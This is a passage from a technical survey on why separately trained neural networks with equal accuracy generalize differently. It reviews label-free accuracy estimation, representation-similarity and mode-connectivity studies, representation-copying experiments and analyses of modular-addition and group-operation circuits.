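Every term on the right side of the equation is known without new labels. With at least three models, a researcher can write the equation for every pair and solve for each model's accuracy on the new data, so two models with the same accuracy on familiar data can get different estimates. On CIFAR-10.1, these estimates were off by 1.1 points on average, compared with 6.0 when plain agreement was used as the estimate. On satellite images from later years and other regions, the two errors were 1.3 and 9.0 points.

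Researchers can also see without labels when the method may be unreliable, because when accuracies didn't lie on a line, agreement rates didn't either. The agreement line had an R² of only 0.23 for tissue scans from a new hospital and 0.42 for photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, and the average errors there were about 5 points. But a good fit doesn't guarantee a good estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, the R² for agreement was 0.996, and the estimates were still about 4 points off.

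Someone with a single training run can use its checkpoints as the collection of models. Baek and colleagues tried this with one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and one ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and their estimates for new photographs were off by an average of 2.2 and 3.6 points. They have no theory of why the agreement line matches the accuracy line. The match appears to be specific to neural networks, since the two lines differed for random forests and several other kinds of classifier.

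### Fine-tuned foundation models

The BERT example suggests that agreement-on-the-line might fail for *foundation models*, large pretrained models that people adapt to many tasks. If fine-tuned copies make the same mistakes, they may keep agreeing on new data even as their accuracy falls. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning many copies of one pretrained model and varying one source of randomness at a time: the initial weights of the *head* (the new final layer that produces the answer), the data order, or which random 10% of the training data was used.

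The image model was CLIP, pretrained on captioned pictures, and the language models were GPT-2 and OPT. The table gives the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the true score. An error of 10% on a true accuracy of 60% would be 6 percentage points.

| What differed between runs | CIFAR-10 to distorted images | Wikipedia questions to Amazon reviews | Wikipedia questions to Reddit | MNLI to SNLI (another inference dataset) |
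|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial head weights | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Data order | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Training subset | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

New head weights gave the best estimates in every column. With the other two sources of randomness, agreement fell much less on the new data than accuracy did, so the line underestimated the loss of accuracy. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the source didn't matter. This fits Summers and Dinneen's finding that every source produced about the same variation in networks trained from scratch. Their finding doesn't carry over to light fine-tuning, where the source did affect the estimates.

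There were exceptions. When GPT-2 wrote out its answers instead of marking a passage in the text, all three sources worked about equally well. For OLMo checkpoints tested without fine-tuning, scores on old and new data were only weakly related, and the method didn't work. On some heavily distorted images, the estimates were off by more than half the true accuracy, although the weaker fit of the agreement line was a warning sign.

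The researchers also combined models from different families, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. The models' accuracies lay on one line, and agreement between models from different families followed the same line. On the shift from MNLI to SNLI, the average error of the estimates fell to 2.9%. A researcher who has fine-tuned only one language model may therefore be able to compare it with other people's models, if those were fine-tuned for the same task.

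These language models are several years old, and agreement between models has since changed. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares different language models, not repeated runs of one training recipe, and uses human readers as its standard. Its score for excess agreement between two models rose from 0.056 for pairs from 2024 to 0.178 for pairs from 2026. Agreement with readers rose by a similar factor, so the increase doesn't simply mean that models share more mistakes. But models still agreed with each other much more than with readers, so using agreement between models to estimate agreement with readers would give too high an estimate.

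### Searching for a rival rule

All these methods rely on chance, or on other people's training choices, to produce models that disagree. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) instead proposes training a second classifier to disagree with the network being evaluated. The method starts from only one trained network and gives an upper limit on its error instead of an estimate.

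They call the second classifier a *critic*. It learns to agree with the network on familiar data and disagree with it on the new data. The *disagreement discrepancy* is the rate at which the two disagree on the new data minus the rate on the familiar data.

The reasoning starts from the correct labels. If we treat them as the answers of one more classifier, the network's disagreement with that classifier is simply its error. So the network's error on the new data equals its error on the familiar data plus its disagreement discrepancy with the correct labels. Nobody knows this last quantity without labelling the new data. But the correct labels were not chosen to make the network look bad, and the critic was. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large. With a margin for sampling noise, this gives

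new error ≤ familiar error + critic's discrepancy + √[(n + 4m) × ln(1/δ) / (2nm)],

where n and m are the numbers of familiar and new examples, and δ is the accepted probability that sampling noise breaks the limit.

Suppose a network has 5% error on familiar data, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of familiar inputs and 30% of new ones, a discrepancy of 26 points. With 10,000 examples of each kind and δ = 1%, the margin is 3.4 points, so the upper limit on the network's error on new data is 5 + 26 + 3.4 = 34.4%.

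The assumption is plausible if some fairly simple rule fits the old labels and is also mostly correct on the new data. If every simple rule that fits the old labels implies that the network does well on the new data, then the network probably does. Rosenfeld and Garg keep the critic simple by making it a linear classifier on either the network's internal features or only its final score for each class.

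They tested the method on 11 image benchmarks and compared it with four methods that estimate accuracy mainly from a network's confidence in its answers. These results are for networks trained in the ordinary way, or in other ways that didn't deliberately hide the difference between old and new data.

| Method | Share of cases in which true error stayed within the prediction | Average distance from true error |
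|---|---|---|
| Critic using internal features | 100% | 28 points |
| Critic using final scores | 99% | 15 points |
| Critic using final scores, without the noise margin | 76% | 8 points |
| Four confidence-based methods | 12–30% | 7–11 points |

The confidence-based methods were closer to the true error on average than the full limits, but they usually underestimated it. The critic's limits were safe but often far too high.

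Rosenfeld and Garg also predicted that their assumption would fail for networks trained to make their internal features look the same on old and new data, because this leaves few differences for the critic to use. For those networks, the limit from final scores held in only 75% of cases.

In principle, a critic can reveal a shortcut that every run shares, because it doesn't need a run that learned something else. If BERT's internal features separate HANS sentences from MNLI sentences, a critic could agree with BERT on MNLI and disagree with it on nearly all the passives for which the shortcut fails, so the limit would be near 100%. But the limit would probably be just as high on the HANS sentences for which the shortcut works, where BERT's true error was about 1%. Rosenfeld and Garg tested only image networks, so it is uncertain how useful the limit would be for language models.

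## Testing whether different generalization has an internal cause

Two runs that answer differently on unfamiliar inputs must differ internally, but independently trained networks always have different weights, even when they behave alike. To find a cause, researchers must identify a particular internal difference that explains why one run generalizes and another doesn't. The weakest evidence is an internal measurement that correlates with generalization. Finding that runs with different behaviour occupy separate regions of weight space is somewhat stronger evidence. Changing a network's internals and seeing its generalization change too is stronger still.

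### Comparing representations

A layer's representation of some inputs is a table of activations, with a row for each unit and a column for each input. Comparing two networks' tables entry by entry is no use, because unit 5 in one doesn't correspond to unit 5 in the other. Suppose one network represents three inputs as the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and another as (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1). Each input has a different point in the two networks, but the second set is the first rotated by 90 degrees, so the inputs have the same arrangement in both.

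Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, compared measures that ignore such rotations:

- *Orthogonal Procrustes distance* rotates or reflects one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, then adds up the squared distances that remain. In the example, it is zero.
- *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) works out how similar the inputs are to one another within each network, then compares the two patterns of similarity.
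- *Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis* (PWCCA) finds directions in the two networks along which their activations correlate most strongly, then takes a weighted average of the correlations. It also ignores stretching, so it would still report a perfect match if the second network's points were ten times as far apart along one axis.

Two simple checks showed that PWCCA was too sensitive to the pretraining seed, while CKA missed large changes. PWCCA rated the seventh layers of two BERT models with different pretraining seeds as less similar than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. To test CKA, Ding and colleagues deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those along which activations varied least. They had to delete 97% of the directions before CKA measured a bigger change than a new seed causes. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier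 that predicted sentiment from the layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would score 50%.

The main test used the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned. Ding and colleagues picked the model with the best accuracy on HANS sentence pairs where the lexical overlap shortcut fails. For each of the other models, they measured how far its representation was from the best model's representation, and how far its accuracy was below the best model's accuracy. They calculated the rank correlation between these two differences, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order. The table gives the averages over all layers and the results of three harder tests.

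| Models | Stress test | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fine-tunings of one BERT-Base | HANS, lexical overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 100 BERT-Medium models (10 pretraining seeds × 10 fine-tuning seeds) | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| The same 100 BERT-Medium models | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 100 ResNet-14 image networks | Distorted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

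All three measures detected differences in out-of-distribution behaviour on HANS, and PWCCA and Procrustes did this better than CKA. All three used only representations of ordinary MNLI sentences, with no out-of-distribution inputs. The HANS result suggests that PWCCA's sensitivity to the seed is not purely a defect.

The measures were nearly useless on the other tests. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little between these models, or that differences in pretraining and fine-tuning are hard to handle together. Even the HANS result has limited practical value, because a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variance in the models' ranks, and the method first needs labelled stress-test data to find the best model.

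*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a larger benchmark, tested 24 measures on image, language and graph networks and found none that works well everywhere. For BERT models that classified film reviews, CKA barely correlated with differences in accuracy (−0.06) but correlated moderately with differences in output probabilities (0.48).

In one test, they planted shortcuts of varying reliability in the training data, then checked whether each similarity measure could group the trained models by the kind of data they had learned from. CKA and Procrustes grouped the ResNet-18 models perfectly, but no measure scored above 0.64 for the BERT models, where 1 is perfect. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two language models rely on the same features.

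### Barriers between fine-tuned models

Another approach looks for a loss barrier between two models. If their weights are θ₁ and θ₂, the straight line between them consists of the models with weights

αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂,

for every α from 0 to 1. At α = 0.5, each weight is the average of the two models' weights.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) used the same 100 BERT models. It first took the five best and five worst models on HANS lexical overlap and measured the loss on ordinary MNLI sentences along straight lines between their weights. The loss stayed low between two good models and between two bad ones, but it rose to form a barrier between a good model and a bad one. Earlier work on images had led researchers to expect no barriers between copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model.

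The comparison of all 100 models used a stricter measure than the barrier between the two ends of the line. This measure, the *convexity gap*, is the highest barrier between any two points on the line. Suppose the loss starts at 0.40, falls to 0.30, rises to 0.38, falls to 0.30 again and ends at 0.40. The loss never exceeds its value at the ends, so the ordinary barrier is zero. But the loss rises by 0.08 between the two low points, so the convexity gap is 0.08.

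Grouping models with small gaps between them gave two clusters. Juneja and colleagues repeated this for two other tasks, using newly fine-tuned BERT models. In QQP, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and the stress test uses questions with rearranged words. In CoLA, it decides whether a sentence is acceptable English, and the stress test uses sentences from different linguistics papers. The table gives average scores, where higher is better. The MNLI scores are accuracies, while QQP and CoLA use other measures.

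| Task | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (100 models) | Ordinary | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| | HANS, lexical overlap | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP (100 models) | Ordinary | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| | Rearranged words | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA (48 models) | Ordinary | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| | Other linguistics papers | 0.537 | 0.576 |

MNLI gives the clearest result. The 12 models in the smaller cluster behave roughly like a *bag-of-words* model, which treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words. They tended to do better than the others on HANS pairs where the constituent shortcut fails, so they are not simply worse models. A model can use that shortcut only if it recognizes grammatical units, so using it is a sign of some sensitivity to syntax. Juneja and colleagues therefore describe the larger cluster as aware of syntax and the smaller one as unaware of it. This interpretation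 is reasonable, but the larger cluster still got 70% of the lexical overlap pairs wrong, so its use of syntax was far from reliable.

The other two tasks provide weaker evidence. On QQP, the clusters differed more clearly in ordinary performance than on the stress test, so model quality could explain much of the difference. On CoLA, the smaller cluster contained only one model, which generalized better than the other 47.

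On QQP, Juneja and colleagues also checked whether longer training would move models from one cluster to the other. Some models near the boundary switched, but those well inside a cluster moved closer to its centre. Researchers may therefore be able to tell fairly early which kind of solution a run will reach.

Two findings make the barriers' role uncertain. The distance between two models' weights also separated the clusters well, so the barriers may just reflect that distance. When the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, they found barriers of similar size but no clear clusters.

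### What a barrier can show about mechanism

A barrier may mean only that two networks arrange the same computation differently. Transformers (the architecture behind BERT and most language models) can be rearranged in more ways than by reordering units without changing their output. For example, one can rotate the whole space in which the layers exchange information, as long as every layer's weights compensate. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues used such rearrangements to find lines with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models (*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, 2025).

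*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extended this to larger models by searching for transformations of both networks that lower the loss along the line between them.

| Model | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |

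Nearly all of the original barrier therefore came from how the weights were arranged. Any remaining barrier is hard to interpret, because the two networks may really differ or the search may have missed a better alignment. Li and Shen found a much higher remaining barrier for OLMo-7B than for a Pythia model of similar size, and suggest that training data, initial weights or the course of training may be responsible.

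This problem is probably less serious for the fine-tuned BERTs, which all started from the same pretrained weights. When Juneja and colleagues searched for a better ordering of the units, their method left every unit in place. They didn't try the wider set of transformations that Li and Shen used.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) conjecture that two models must use different mechanisms if a barrier remains between them after the best possible alignment. They call two models *mechanistically similar* if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance unaffected. For example, two models are mechanistically dissimilar if changing the background hurts the performance of only one of them.

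This definition concerns which input features a model uses, not how it computes with them. Two networks that solve XOR by different steps count as mechanistically similar because they give the same answer to every input. The definition is suitable for studying shortcuts, but not for determining whether two models use the same algorithm.

Lubana and colleagues tested their conjecture by adding a small box to CIFAR-10 images, whose position indicated the correct class. Networks trained with the boxes relied on them, while networks trained without them used the picture. The straight line between the two kinds of network crossed a loss barrier, even after reordering units. But they easily found a curved path with low loss all the way, and note that such a path always exists between large enough networks. The evidence for different mechanisms therefore comes only from barriers on straight lines.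 The researchers proved the conjecture for a simplified network with one hidden layer, but the support for larger networks is experimental.

The absence of a barrier doesn't show that two models use the same mechanism. In the two-weight model of stars and moons, one run ended with weights of 0.7 for shape and 0.3 for location, and the other with 0.2 and 0.8. Every model on the line between them, including their average of 0.45 and 0.55, has weights that add up to 1. All of these models therefore fit the training data perfectly, and there is no barrier. Yet the two runs disagree about a star in a moon's place. Lubana and colleagues make the same point about linear models in general.

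Their fine-tuning experiments are useful in practice because they show that a network can learn to use the picture and still rely on the box when there is one. They trained a ResNet-18 on images of which 60% had the informative box, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. It reached 76% accuracy on images without boxes, but accuracy fell to 24% when they put boxes in random places. When they kept the box and replaced the picture with one from another class, the network still gave the answer indicated by the box 83% of the time.

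They then added two terms to the fine-tuning loss. One creates a barrier between the old and new weights, and the other makes the network represent images similarly with and without boxes. Accuracy with random boxes rose to 73%, and on replaced pictures the network's predictions matched the box only 9% of the time, which is about chance. Both terms were important, so the barrier alone doesn't explain the improvement.

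### Supplying a correct representation

Distances and barriers can show that runs that behave differently also differ internally, but the internal difference might be a side effect of something else. Yang and Park tried to rule this out by directly changing the representation in their 278 small transformers, which were pretrained on statements about cities. After being fine-tuned to calculate angles, the models had scored between 7% and 50% on examples that mixed cities from the Americas with cities from the rest of the world.

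An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle. Random guessing would score about 6%, and always giving the most common angle would score 10%. Yang and Park set a higher threshold of 20.5%, because models that had never seen the two regions related during pretraining sometimes reached 20%. Only 62 of the 278 runs passed it.

They first checked whether small differences in pretraining loss could be responsible by fine-tuning 266 runs from the point where each had reached the same loss. Accuracy still ranged from 8% to 45%.

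Yang and Park took ten runs and trained new networks by pairing each run's initial weights with the data orders of the other nine. Of the 90 new combinations, 14 passed the threshold and two reached 30%. The best original run had scored 41%, but runs with its initial weights and other data orders averaged only 15%, and runs with its data order and other initial weights averaged 18%. The best new combination scored 36%, although its initial weights came from a run that had scored 30% and its data order from one that had scored 25%. Yang and Park trained each combination only once, so individual scores are uncertain.

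They then looked for a cause in the *representation* of each city, which they took from the fifth of the model's six layers. In one experiment, they supplied the correct map by converting each city's true coordinates into a list of 128 numbers and adding it to the model's activations wherever the city appeared. They did this at every layer after the first, throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. The model learned this linear conversion during training.

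| Coordinates supplied | Accuracy on familiar combinations | Accuracy on mixed examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 17% |
| Another city's (shuffled) | 87% | 17% |
| The correct ones | 97% | 90% |

Coordinates might help simply by giving the model a consistent label for each city, even if the map is wrong. The shuffled coordinates control for this because they keep the labels consistent but make the map wrong, and with them the benefit on mixed examples disappears. In another check, removing the correct coordinates at test time reduced accuracy to chance or below, so the model had come to depend on the map it was given.

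This shows that a correct representation is enough for good generalization in this task. The supplied map was far better than any the original runs had learned, so the experiment doesn't show that differences in representation caused those runs to differ. It also used a separate version of the setup, so its scores can be compared only with one another.

### Copying a representation from one run to another

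To explain the natural differences, Yang and Park copied the representation of a run that generalized well (the *teacher*) into two that generalized badly. They continued each poor run's pretraining with an additional loss,

‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²,

where h₅ stands for the activations after layer 5, x is the input text, and θ and θ_teacher are the weights of the poor run and the teacher. The loss is the squared distance between the two sets of activations. If the poor run's activations were (1, 3) and the teacher's were (2, 1), it would be 1² + 2² = 5. Training lowers this loss by making the poor run represent the text as the teacher does. This stage used only ordinary pretraining text, with no examples of the new task. The researchers kept the loss on during fine-tuning, so that the copied representation would survive.

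Accuracy on mixed examples rose to 28% in one poor run and 27% in the other. The table compares these results with those from other treatments, each of which tests a simpler explanation.

| Treatment | Run A | Run B | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9% | 7% | (baseline) |
| Extra pretraining, nothing copied | 10% | – | More training is enough |
| Limiting changes to the run's own representation during fine-tuning | 9% | 10% | Any restraint during fine-tuning is enough |
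| Copying the teacher's behaviour | 7% | 7% | Copying anything from the teacher is enough |
| Copying its behaviour with five times the weight | 11% | 10% | The behaviour loss was too weak |
| Copying the representation, then ordinary fine-tuning | 13% | 10% | The loss isn't needed during fine-tuning |
| Copying the representation before and during fine-tuning | 28% | 27% | (full method) |

To copy behaviour, the researchers trained the poor run to match the teacher's next-character probabilities on the same pretraining text. This made the outputs more alike, but generalization stayed at the floor. The *KL divergence*, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, fell from 0.060 to 0.026 for run A and from 0.095 to 0.021 for run B.

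This comparison may be a little unfair. The poor runs already agreed with the teacher on the most likely next character 81% of the time, and copying raised this only to 83–84%. Ordinary text may contain few examples that reveal how the teacher differs from the poor runs. The experiment shows that copying the teacher's answers on ordinary text isn't enough, but copying its answers to well-chosen questions might work better.

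Theory gives some reason to expect the result, though. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that two models with almost no KL divergence between them can still have dissimilar representations. Matching a teacher's outputs therefore doesn't guarantee that a model acquires the teacher's representation.

Yang and Park also applied the method to models whose pretraining data never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. These models had learned two separate maps, and none passed the threshold in 30 fine-tuning runs. None passed in the 25 runs that added the missing statements after pretraining, either. But copying the representation of a teacher that had seen both regions together raised one of these models from 8% to 32%, while copying the teacher's behaviour left it at 8%.

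The researchers copied the representations of 274 teacher runs, one at a time, into the same poorly generalizing run, which had scored 7%. Every teacher raised its score, the best to 32%. The improvement correlated strongly (r = 0.70) with the teacher's own generalization, but only when that was measured after a form of fine-tuning that limits changes to the representation. In a smaller test with 29 teachers, the correlation with their scores after ordinary fine-tuning was −0.21.

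This complicates the explanation, because the original range of 7% to 50% came from ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and Park answer that ordinary fine-tuning also changes the representation, more in some runs than in others. The more a run's weights changed, the worse it tended to generalize (r = −0.40). On this account, a model's final performance depends on both the representation it starts with and how much fine-tuning changes it.

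### Testing the explanation in language models

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with the public Pythia runs, using ten seeds at each of two sizes. They invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries, and fine-tuned the models on text that stated which city each person lived in and which country each city was in. For 240 of the people, the text also answered the question of which country they lived in. The test asked that question about the other 160, so the models had to combine two facts they had learned separately. Guessing would score 5%.

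After ordinary fine-tuning, the 160M models scored between 21% and 32%, and the 410M models between 30% and 54%. The researchers then copied representations from strong runs into weak ones during fine-tuning. As a control, they used the same loss to hold each weak run close to its own pretrained representation. The next table gives results from the deeper layers.

| Weak run | Ordinary fine-tuning | Held to its own representation | Given a strong run's representation |
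|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, layer 10 of 12 | 22% | 26% | 40% |
| First 410M run, layers 20 and 22 of 24 | 28% | 34–42% | 47–56% |
| Second 410M run, layers 20 and 22 of 24 | 37% | 31–37% | 48–55% |

The control matters most for the first 410M run, where holding the model to its own representation produced a good part of the improvement, though copying still did better. Across 24 combinations of run, layer and loss strength at these two layers, every copied model beat every control in 22. Copying behaviour didn't work here either, although the models agreed with their teacher on 92–96% of next tokens by the end. This high agreement answers much of the objection about the city models, where agreement had barely increased.

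The method needed careful tuning. Copying from early layers gave no benefit beyond the control. In a first attempt on the 410M models, which used layers 8 and 12 and a stronger loss, copying never beat the control and in one case did much worse (28% against 40%). Later runs used deeper layers and a weaker loss. The reported scores are each model's best during fine-tuning, so they are all somewhat optimistic. If the weak 410M runs were seeds 3 and 4, whose pretraining went badly, copying may have repaired faulty pretraining, which would not explain why equally good runs differ.

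### How much the representation explains

These experiments give much stronger evidence of an internal cause than a correlation or a barrier could, because generalization changed when Yang and Park changed the representation, and the controls rule out the most obvious alternatives. But copying raised the poor runs only to 28% and 27%, and the teacher in the main experiment belonged to a group that scored at least 40%, so copying closed at most about 60% of the gap. Either the copying was imperfect or something outside the copied layer also affects generalization.

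It is also unclear which property of the representation is responsible. Yang and Park tried simple summaries of each map, such as how spread out it was and how far apart it placed the two regions, but none had a correlation above 0.16 with later generalization. A better predictor was how accurately a linear formula could read the correct angle from the model's activations before fine-tuning. The 27 runs that scored highest on this measure included 7 of the 15 best but missed the other 8, whereas a random 27 would include one or two of the best.

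The main experiments used tiny models and an artificial task with a known correct map. For most real tasks, nobody knows what the ideal representation would look like, so a researcher can copy from a better run but can't supply the ideal one directly. The Pythia results show that copying can work in ordinary language models, but the Pythia models tested were small, and the facts they had to combine were invented.

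The explanation also doesn't carry over directly to the differences on HANS. Yang and Park trace generalization to what a run learned in pretraining, but the 100 BERT models all started from the same pretrained weights, so the difference between the bag-of-words models and the others must have arisen during fine-tuning. Copying a middle layer from one of the better models into one of the 12 would test whether the representation is also responsible for the differences on HANS.

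## Checking whether equal accuracy hides different algorithms

To show that two trained networks use different algorithms, a researcher has to know what each one computes. This is rarely possible for a language model but sometimes possible for a small network trained on arithmetic, because mathematicians understand the task completely and the researcher can test every possible input.

### Addition on a circle

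The most studied task is *modular addition*, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a clock face p is 12, so 9 + 5 = 2. The network receives two numbers a and b, scores every possible answer c, and outputs the one with the highest score. With p = 59, there are only 3,481 input pairs to check.

The network receives the numbers as arbitrary labels, so it has to learn that 5 comes after 4. Training often arranges the numbers around a circle, with the number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k, called the *frequency*, is how many times you go around the circle while counting from 0 to p. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network can then add numbers by adding their angles, because angles wrap around after a full turn as the numbers do at p.

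A single circle barely separates the correct answer from its neighbours. If p = 59 and each answer's score is the cosine of its angle from the correct one, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994. Networks therefore add up the scores from several circles, each with a different frequency. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the correct answer scores 3 and no other answer scores more than 1.94.

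### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two algorithms that both start from such circles. The *clock*, which Nanda and colleagues had already found in a trained network, adds the two angles. At one frequency, its score for answer c is

cos(w(a + b − c)).

The *pizza* takes the point halfway between a and b. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the point is on. Its score is

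|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the halfway point's distance from the centre. The table shows what both formulas give for three sums on a clock face (p = 12, k = 1), all of which equal 2.

| Sum | Clock score for 2 | Clock score for 3 | Pizza score for 2 | Pizza score for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

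The pizza algorithm fails on 10 + 4 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get low scores. Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

The algorithms also need different operations. The clock algorithm has to multiply values from one input by values from the other. A transformer can do this with *attention*, the part of the network that mixes information from different positions in the input. The pizza algorithm needs only addition and absolute values, which ordinary hidden units can calculate.

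Zhong and colleagues used these differences to build tests, and illustrated them on one network of each kind:

- *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a score changes when a's point moves slightly with how it changes when b's point does. The pizza uses only the sum of the two points, so the changes should match. The similarity was 99% for the pizza network and 33% for the clock network.
- *Distance irrelevance* is the spread in the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the spread among all pairs. It is low if a − b largely determines the score, as in the pizza. The values were 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

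*The Clock and the Pizza* also compares both formulas with the pizza network's scores when the network is cut down to one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

### What decided which algorithm appeared

Which algorithm a network learned depended mostly on its architecture and settings. Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers, varying their width and how much their attention could depend on the input. Networks with nearly fixed attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and those with normal attention mostly learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed more input-dependent attention to learn the clock algorithm.

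Chance also played some part. Zhong and colleagues trained very wide transformers with normal attention and got one that used the pizza algorithm "after several tries", so other runs with the same setup had turned out differently. They don't give the number of tries, so we can't estimate how often this setup produces a pizza. Their main experiment can't isolate the effect of the seed either, because they drew new settings for each run.

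Many networks fitted neither description. By the researchers' strict standard, only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged them along lines or in three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later study. These counts suggest that how often circles appear depends on the architecture and on how strictly one defines a circle, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

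### Which components recur across seeds

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two claims about identically trained networks. *Strong universality* means that they all learn the same components. *Weak universality* means that they follow the same principles but may implement them with different components.

They trained networks on several *groups*, which are sets of operations you can combine and undo. One example is modular addition, where the operations are rotations. Another is S₅, the 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where the network has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as two shuffles in a row.

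Their proposed algorithm turns each operation into a matrix (a grid of numbers), chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. Most groups allow several such translations, and the basic ones are called *irreps*, short for irreducible representations. If ρ(a) is the matrix for operation a, the score for answer c is

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)),

where c⁻¹ undoes c and tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. This score is highest when c is the correct answer. For modular addition, each frequency has its own irrep, and the formula becomes 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the clock's score.

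Chughtai and colleagues concluded that every network used this algorithm, but with different irreps. The table shows four seeds each for transformers trained on addition with p = 113 and simpler networks without attention trained on S₅.

| Seed | Frequencies used for addition | Irreps used for S₅ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 | sign, standard-sign, standard, 5d-a |
| 2 | 43, 53, 52, 49 | sign, standard |
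| 3 | 25, 56, 33, 19 | sign, standard, 5d-b |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 | sign, standard |

Only one frequency, 56, appears in more than one of the transformers. The difference in frequencies is less important than it looks, because 113 is prime and renumbering the inputs can therefore turn any frequency into any other. The numbers are also just arbitrary labels to the network. The training recipe therefore does not favor any frequency, and which ones a network uses depends on chance.

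The S₅ irreps aren't interchangeable in this way. The sign irrep records only whether a shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, so it can't solve the task alone. Over 50 seeds, networks most often learned the sign and standard irreps, sometimes learned others, and never learned the six-dimensional one. A study of one network that used only sign and standard would have missed the other irreps that some networks learned.

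### Two explanations of the same networks

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the S₅ setup but reached a different conclusion. Nearly every hidden unit sorted the shuffles into *cosets*, equal-sized classes such as "all shuffles that move the fifth card to second place". They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the sign irrep.

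For example, one unit can test whether two shuffles together move a card from place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether it moves the card to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second contributes the opposite of the value for whichever place it moves to place 1. The card ends up in place 1 only if the two contributions sum to 0. If the first shuffle moves the card from place 5 to place 2 and the second moves the card in place 2 to place 1, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. If the second shuffle instead moves the card in place 4 to place 1, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. The network can identify the combined shuffle from 25 such tests, one for each pair of places.

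Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅. In 126 of them, removing every unit that didn't sort by coset left accuracy unchanged. They also replaced the units' usual rule, which turns negative sums into zero, with one that takes the absolute value. The coset account predicts that this will help, because any sum other than zero means "no". The loss did fall. They argue that Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits the coset account equally well, since counting shared cosets produces scores that correlate with the matrix formula.

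In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both observations were correct. In every network they examined, units used a single irrep and also sorted by coset. But neither account fully explained how the units together produced the answer. They filled part of this gap by showing that the weights contain small sets of vectors that the group's operations rearrange among themselves. For the standard irrep of S₅, each set has five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions.

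This also explains why some irreps are more common than others. The standard and standard-sign irreps have matrices of the same size, but a complete circuit needs at least 25 units for the standard irrep and 100 for the standard-sign irrep. Chughtai and colleagues' main networks had only 128 hidden units.

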